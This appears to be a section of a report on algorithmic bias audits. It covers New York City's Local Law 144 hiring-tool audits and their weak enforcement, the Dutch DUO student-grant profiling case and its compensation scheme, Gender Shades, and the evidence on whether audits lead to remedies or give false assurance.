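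The law was also meant to help applicants choose where to apply. The students often failed to find a notice or an audit even after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use these documents.

### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. There was no central register, so they searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. Some organisations had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

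They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and, where the report named one, one position. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. However, not all such software makes recommendations, so the difference between 2% and 98% does not measure how many companies broke the law.

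In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study found nine low ratios among 386 (2.3%), but part of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. An audit that covers every category has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, about 41% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample.

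All of the low ratios came from results by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women alone. Across the audits, 23% of the breakdowns contained a low ratio. In 41% of those cases, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's, and the other cases showed no clear pattern. The law does not require auditors to test for statistical significance, and chance probably explains some of the low ratios, since groups defined by both race and sex can be very small.

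Auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. No impact ratio should be above 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that was. Most of these ratios arose because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 60%, a large group 50% and a third group 42%. The third group's ratio is 0.70 if the auditor compares it with the small group, but 0.84, which is above the threshold, if the auditor excludes the small group and compares it with the large group instead.

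#### Random scores and repeated results

Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the source for the rest. In some cases, the auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such a test cannot detect bias, because the scores do not depend on how the tool treats real people. If an auditor gives random scores to 5,000 imaginary men and 5,000 imaginary women, about half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratio will be close to 1. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

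The city had set no requirements for test data, to allow flexibility while good practice developed. The summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and how they obtained or made it. Readers need to check that explanation to discount a test based on random scores, because the ratios alone would suggest that the tool performed well.

Audits based on real records can also reveal little about the employer that posts them. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group had carried out all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found repeated results. Because of this repetition, the 116 audits represent fewer than 116 separate tests. Sharing results may be lawful, because employers can use the same audit of pooled data if each has contributed records or is using the tool for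 the first time. But readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, so readers cannot tell whether pooling hid disparities like those in the pymetrics records. For tools that produce scores, auditors must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large disparity at the employer's own cut-off, such as the top 10% of applicants.

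#### Missing information

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for most of them. The city does not let auditors estimate the missing data. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, under their widest bounds, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure would fall to 28% if the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

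Both percentages are based on the lowest values the ratios could take, so they do not estimate how many tools are biased. They also include ratios that were already below 0.8 in the published audit. For many of these tools, readers cannot tell from the published summaries whether the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule. Reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected would narrow the range, but the law does not require auditors to do this.

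In 86% of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. Some tables listed a selection rate that did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors used data from the same period as the earlier report, so they did not cover the tool's latest year of use.

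Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made broad claims. One dashboard marked every result green, meaning "clear", in an audit that relied entirely on test data. Another auditor said tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic group was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm with a failing result.

Auditors have also criticised the law. Those interviewed by Groves and colleagues said they struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let dishonest firms choose favourable data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) raise concerns about the data, the range of groups covered and the impact ratio. They work for Eticas, which built software to automate these audits and would gain business from a broader law, but the published audits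 support their concerns.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

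The 17 were potential violations, and one company could account for several. The comparison also covers only companies that had posted something, and the city relied on publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union to find them. Companies that should have published an audit but never did would not have been included.

The city depended on complaints to find violations, but when the state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general information line, 75% of them never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had its own enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when judging the 32 companies. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded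 that the city had this power and rarely used it.

#### The city's reply

Before the review appeared, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, defended its approach to the City Council. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed and had not received many complaints. The department therefore put education first. In its response to the Comptroller, it also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

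The lack of resources is a fair defence of limited enforcement, but the small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Most test calls were misrouted, and applicants rarely know whether an employer has used a covered tool.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, consult technical experts, check that audits take place every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. If the department keeps to that position, employers who publish nothing will still have little reason to expect an investigation.

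#### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since appointed a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In autumn 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

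These changes make enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but much of the new activity concerns prices, fees and subscriptions. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law, and the Comptroller's review described such actions as rare.

Stricter enforcement could also keep more audits private. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which would generally keep the findings confidential. Employers could then correct faults before a regulator found them, but the public would not learn about them.

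### What a weak law still produced

Local Law 144 has done more to produce information than to protect applicants. Before it took effect, most paid audits were confidential under non-disclosure agreements. The law let Gerchick and colleagues compare 116 audits from at least 11 auditors, and they released the results as an open dataset. Wright and colleagues, though critical of the law, credit it with making more information public and creating a market for auditors. Future lawmakers can also learn from the random scores and contradictory tables which rules need to be more precise.

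Local Law 144 sets no passing mark, which may have made employers more willing to publish low ratios. More than half of the published audits contained one, and this does not violate the law. A strict limit of 0.8 would give employers a stronger reason to claim an exemption, or to adjust a tool until it narrowly passed on the data chosen for the audit. Without a limit, though, an employer that finds a large disparity can publish it, change nothing and still comply. Other discrimination laws apply, but someone has to bring a case under them.

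The published data cannot show how common bias is in New York's hiring tools or whether the law has reduced it. Employers who published their audit results may have had better results than those who did not, and nobody knows how many tools the law covers.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register, a standard format that computers can read, and a requirement to file an audit before using a tool. A register would make audits easier to find and preserve, but it would not end null compliance, because employers who considered themselves exempt would still file nothing. The city would also need those employers to declare which tools they use and why the law does not cover them.

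### A similar problem in forensic DNA software

More detailed standards do not necessarily solve these problems. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of software that US crime laboratories use to judge whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample. These audits test reliability, not fairness between groups. The audit standard, ASB 018, is meant to make each laboratory determine which kinds of sample the software can handle, so that staff use it only on those. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

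The researchers examined five audit reports from four laboratories and concluded that all five could be read as meeting the standard. None of the reports ruled out any kind of sample because of the software's failures. One laboratory found that the software missed true contributors up to 16% of the time in some tests, yet reported that the software had performed "as expected". In two audits, the software was given the correct number of people in each mixture, which analysts have to estimate in real cases. In another laboratory's audit, analysts underestimated that number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The audits could still satisfy the standard because it tells laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" errors in the estimate, without defining an unacceptable result.

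Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could, and a professional assessor might be stricter. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and only one claimed to comply with it. The study therefore shows what the wording allows, not how often laboratories take advantage of it. Two of the researchers also testify regularly as expert witnesses in cases involving DNA evidence. The researchers recommend that standards specify who must do what and the minimum testing required. For hiring tools, such a standard could require auditors to test the cut-off the employer uses, and could specify what the employer must do if the disparity exceeds a set limit.

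## How far audits find real harms and change systems

An audit can meet every legal requirement without helping anyone. People who call an audit a success often treat three claims as one, though each needs separate evidence: that the audit found a disparity, that the disparity hurt people, and that the audit led to a remedy.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system treats groups differently | Rates by group, or a paired test, with an allowance for chance |
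| The difference hurt people | What happened to the people affected, compared with what would otherwise have happened |
| The audit led to a remedy | A change after the audit, and a reason to think it would not have happened anyway |

The pymetrics records support only the claim of a disparity, because they do not show whom employers hired. A Dutch case about student grants provides good evidence for all three claims, though the audits came late.

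### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Netherlands pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, and some students claim it while secretly living at home. From 2012 to June 2023 the student-finance agency, DUO, looked for them in four steps, which a letter to parliament from the education ministry describes (Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*):

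1. A risk profile gave each student points for age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and sorted students into six risk categories.
2. DUO staff went through the list and chose whom to visit.
3. An outside firm visited the address or questioned the neighbours, and wrote a report.
4. DUO decided whether the student had been entitled to the grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

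The profile was a short set of rules and involved no machine learning. It gave higher scores to younger students, vocational students and those living near their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that DUO used the profile on more than 350,000 students. Ethnicity was not an input. A DUO spokesman told DutchNews.nl (2023) that the agency did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on that basis.

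#### Who raised the alarm

DUO had received warnings for years. During early trials of the checks in 2010, it was known that staff mainly chose vocational students with names that did not sound Dutch. The consultancy PwC later found that nobody had acted on this, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Two lawyers also reported suspicions of ethnic profiling (Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*).

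One student of Turkish background wrote to DUO about a visit in 2014. He alleged that the inspectors had told his aunt, "we see a lot of that with your kind". DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that he made a formal complaint in 2021, but DUO did nothing until the broadcaster NOS asked about it. DUO had not formally evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012, and it saw no reason to do so after the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, in which the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

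In June 2023 the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative newsroom Investico, NOS and the newspaper Trouw reported that 97% of the students in court cases over the grant had a migration background. They had questioned lawyers, 32 of whom had represented accused students, according to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). The figure was weak statistical evidence of biased selection because it left out everyone DUO had scored or visited who never went to court. The minister nevertheless responded by immediately stopping the risk-based selection and switching to random checks.

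#### What the later audits measured

PwC examined the checks on behalf of the ministry, without data on students' origins. It concluded that DUO had probably checked applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background more often than the risk profile would predict. On 1 March 2024 the minister accepted that this was indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and apologised.

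Statistics Netherlands then supplied group totals on the origins of more than 300,000 students. The non-profit foundation Algorithm Audit used them to compare groups at each step. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these results for 2014:

| Outcome | Likelihood for students of non-European background, relative to those of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The profile rated them high risk | 2.0 times |
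| Staff chose them for a visit | 6.2 times |
| They received a visit that revealed no misuse | 3.0 times |

Most of the disparity arose when staff chose among the students the algorithm had rated. Among students rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to choose those of non-European background, and among those rated low risk, 1.8 times. If those ratios had held, staff would still have chosen students of non-European background between 1.8 and 5.5 times as often, even if the profile had rated both groups alike. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this part of the disparity. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and suggests that their instructions may have contributed, for example by ruling out visits to student houses.

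The table also implies that visits to students of non-European background found misuse more often. These students were 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a visit but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing, so their share of fruitless visits was about half as high (3.0 ÷ 6.2 = 0.48). This does not prove that the selection was accurate, because DUO itself decided from the inspectors' reports what counted as misuse, and it lost a quarter of the court cases. Algorithm Audit concluded that the random sample was too small to show whether these students actually misused the grant more often.

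Random samples from 2014 and 2017 made it possible to test the profile. Age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain ranges and for students in higher education. DUO could have learned this years earlier from its own data.

Holstege and colleagues asked whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on origin. Their program starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the risk ratings vary most. It then checks on separate data whether the most unusual cluster differs from the rest. In records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019, it found a cluster with many vocational students living near their parents, a description that fits the students the profile disadvantaged.

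The result is modest because the profile gave extra points for vocational education and short distances, so a cluster of high scorers was almost bound to have those features. Only the data from Statistics Netherlands connected these features with migration background. The method can give an auditor a list of groups to investigate, and Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for experts.

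#### From apology to compensation

In October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because the selection had been discriminatory, and annulled DUO's decision. The minister expected other courts to agree. In November he decided to reverse all the fines and grant reclaims that had resulted from risk-based checks since 2012, affecting about 10,000 students, and set aside €61 million. The Dutch data protection authority also found the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful, as Computable reports.

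In April 2026 the government accepted liability for further damage (Ministerie van OCW (2026)). DUO had selected nearly 25,000 students for visits. The government is offering €500 each to the roughly 12,000 who received a visit but no penalty. The roughly 10,000 who lost money can take €2,000 plus interest or have their losses assessed individually. Up to 4,000 people whom inspectors visited during the 2009 to 2012 trials can also apply. The scheme should finish in 2030, 20 years after the first known warning, and will cost about €80 million, roughly half of it for administration.

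Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the state can no longer prove who they were. The old checks have also made it harder to design better ones. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that DUO is working on a new risk model but lacks enough reliable data to validate it. Meanwhile, DUO checks students at random, and a trial in which it asked them for proof such as a rental contract went well. A state commission has advised the government to abandon data-driven profiling and check either a random sample of people or everyone (Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*).

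### How other cases came to light

Users have found bias in several systems that their owners had already tested. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter's software cropped a user's picture of himself with a Black colleague to show only the user. Other users tried their own pictures, compared results and argued about the cause. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. In another case, a team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

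Shen and colleagues argue that users notice faults in a system because they use it in ways its developers did not expect and know things the developers do not. The study used cases that had attracted attention, so it cannot show how many faults users overlook.

A lawsuit can start from one applicant's experience. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which could make it liable under employment law. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

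Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. One man's rejections cannot establish that, because they don't show how other applicants fared. Mobley's lawyers would need rejection rates by age, race and disability. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records, which an outside researcher could only request.

Which route works depends on what the affected people can see. Twitter users could see the cropped picture and repeat the test in seconds, but students could not see whom else DUO had visited, and job applicants do not know who got an interview. Formal audits are most valuable when one person's experience reveals little and someone has to compare thousands of cases.

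### Whether a disparity hurts people

DUO has records of who had to repay a grant, and many former students have told the ministry that the penalties harmed their mental health. In most audits, the link between disparity and harm is less direct; for example, a biased recommendation does not harm an applicant if recruiters ignore it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people ignore biased AI recommendations. They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants saw five candidates, four of them equally qualified, and picked three to interview. The candidates' names and memberships signalled their race. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was neutral or favoured one race.

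People who worked alone or with a neutral system chose candidates of each race at about the same rate. When the system favoured a group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor. The effect can change, as taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit a stereotype by 13%.

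The experiment undermines the common assurance that a human makes the final decision. But the candidates were equally qualified, which left participants little reason to overrule the system, and a bad choice had no business consequences. Recruiters who know the job and see clear differences between applicants may follow recommendations less closely.

Generated images can also influence judgement. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, most of which depicted white men. Participants chose which of six people, differing in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man about 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

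The six-percentage-point shift was measured soon after exposure and concerns a guess about strangers. Mucher and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sim and colleagues in which biased AI output increased viewers' implicit bias. Neither result shows that anyone lost a job. The simulated hiring exercise by Alvero and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because people who had seen unusually attractive generated faces advanced fewer real candidates. Evidence from actual employers would be more convincing, but it would have to separate the effect of generated pictures from that of other pictures people see.

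### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The clearest evidence that an audit can change products comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

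Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not examined.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
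| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released better versions. General progress in the technology is a poor explanation, because Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, were still making errors at about the rate the other three had started from. However, the comparison covers only five companies and has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, and the researchers did not choose at random which companies to name. They also reused the photographs, so the companies may have improved more on this test than on other faces.

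The retest is only narrow evidence of a remedy, because it shows that the products made fewer mistakes, but not that the mistakes had hurt anyone or that customers used the better versions fairly. A more accurate product may also appeal more to people who want to use it for surveillance.

### Which kinds of audit were followed by change

To look for such changes across the field, Birhane and colleagues examined 341 academic studies. They also examined the work of prominent auditors outside universities and recorded what followed.

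| Auditor | What followed |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A Justice Department settlement that stopped Facebook using a targeting tool for housing advertisements; the end of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients |
| Campaign groups | A court order against benefit cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho |
| Lawyers acting for affected people | The reversal of an algorithm that graded British school-leavers; the end of one that sorted visa applications |
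| Regulators | Fines, such as £12.7 million for TikTok's misuse of children's data |
| Paid consultancies | Mostly unclear or unpublished |
| Academics | Often unclear; some corrected products and withdrawn datasets |

Birhane and colleagues judged that audits by journalists had the most impact. Academic auditors usually aimed to publish and seldom asked anyone to act. Only 14% of the abstracts for academic audits of products, models and algorithms mentioned accountability. The audits that worked tended to name a company, make a specific demand and reach people who could press for it. Birhane and colleagues found that these choices mattered more than whether the auditor was an insider or when the audit took place.

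Paid auditors may have prompted unpublicized changes, but the best-known example is discouraging. HireVue stopped using facial analysis in its assessments after an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, but only once a campaign group had also filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

The table does not measure how often audits succeed. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues examined two outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, chosen because they were prominent, and outlets become prominent partly through investigations that get results. They did not count the investigations that led to nothing, and they defined impact broadly enough to include media coverage. Journalists can also choose the most shocking cases, which might have led to change no matter who exposed them.

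The DUO case fits their account. Staff knowledge and formal complaints changed nothing in 13 years, but a press investigation with crude statistics stopped the selection immediately. The careful measurements came later and helped establish that the selection had no justification. The minister relied on that conclusion when he reversed 10,000 decisions.

### The charge of false assurance

Some critics think that a weak audit does more harm than no audit. The system's owner can cite it in answer to complaints, and people who might have investigated may assume that somebody already has. Even an honest audit can have this effect if its scope is narrow. For example, an auditor who had checked only whether DUO's profile used ethnicity would have passed it.

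There are clear published examples of audits giving unwarranted assurance. Twitter's users found a fault that the company's own test had missed. In New York, some of the audits posted under Local Law 144 used random scores, which could not have revealed bias. These examples show that audits can miss problems and that system owners cite them anyway, but not that anyone was worse off as a result. Twitter's users, for example, were not reassured and kept testing.

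Outsiders may also be harder to mislead than critics fear. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites research finding that outside stakeholders and the public did not see internal audits as credible or independent. The greater danger may be that an organisation's own managers have little reason to pay for another audit after a favourable one.

Defenders reply that even a partial audit deters and informs. The argument that it informs is strong. New York's audits, despite their faults, gave researchers previously confidential material, and Amsterdam's tests gave the city grounds to abandon its welfare model. A partial audit can also lead to a better one. Algorithm Audit had no data on students' origins for its first report on DUO, and extended the work once Statistics Netherlands supplied them.

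There is less evidence for deterrence, where exposing one organisation frightens others into checking their own systems. Amazon and Kairos did not improve after *Gender Shades*, though they had had only about six months, and DUO did not review its profile in the years after the childcare-benefit scandal. An organisation may respond more readily to the prospect of an audit of its own system. Published results cannot rule this out, because they would not show employers who quietly dropped a biased tool before an audit.

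On present evidence, audits seem most likely to give false assurance when the system's owner chooses the question and the data and publishes only a verdict. Stating which groups and steps an audit left out makes a weak audit easier to recognise but does not force anyone to act on the findings.

### A study that could settle the dispute

A city that introduced compulsory audits in stages could fairly test their effects. It would first need a register of the tools in use. It would then randomly assign employers to one of three groups: no audit for the first year, a narrow audit that ends in a certificate, or a fuller audit with published data and a duty to respond. A separate team that didn't know the group assignments would measure every employer's tool at the start and the end, using the same method.

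If narrow audits give false assurance, employers with a certificate should correct fewer disparities than employers with no audit. If narrow audits deter employers from using biased tools, audited employers should correct more, and some should repair or drop their tools before the audit begins. A study testing this would have to follow employers who stopped using a tool, because otherwise it would count those who switched to a worse one as successes.

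The study would not have to be very large. If 20% of tools show adverse impact without audits and audits reduce this to 10%, the formula used earlier for rates of biased output gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 employers per group. Detecting a fall to 15% would take about 900 per group.

A cheaper experiment could test whether people defer more to a biased tool when they believe it has passed an audit. Researchers could repeat the University of Washington exercise with the same biased recommendations for everyone, and tell one group but not another that the tool had passed a bias audit. If the group told about the audit overruled the tool less often, the certificate would have made the bias more harmful. A third group could see the audit's figures instead of the verdict, which would show whether fuller reporting makes people more careful.
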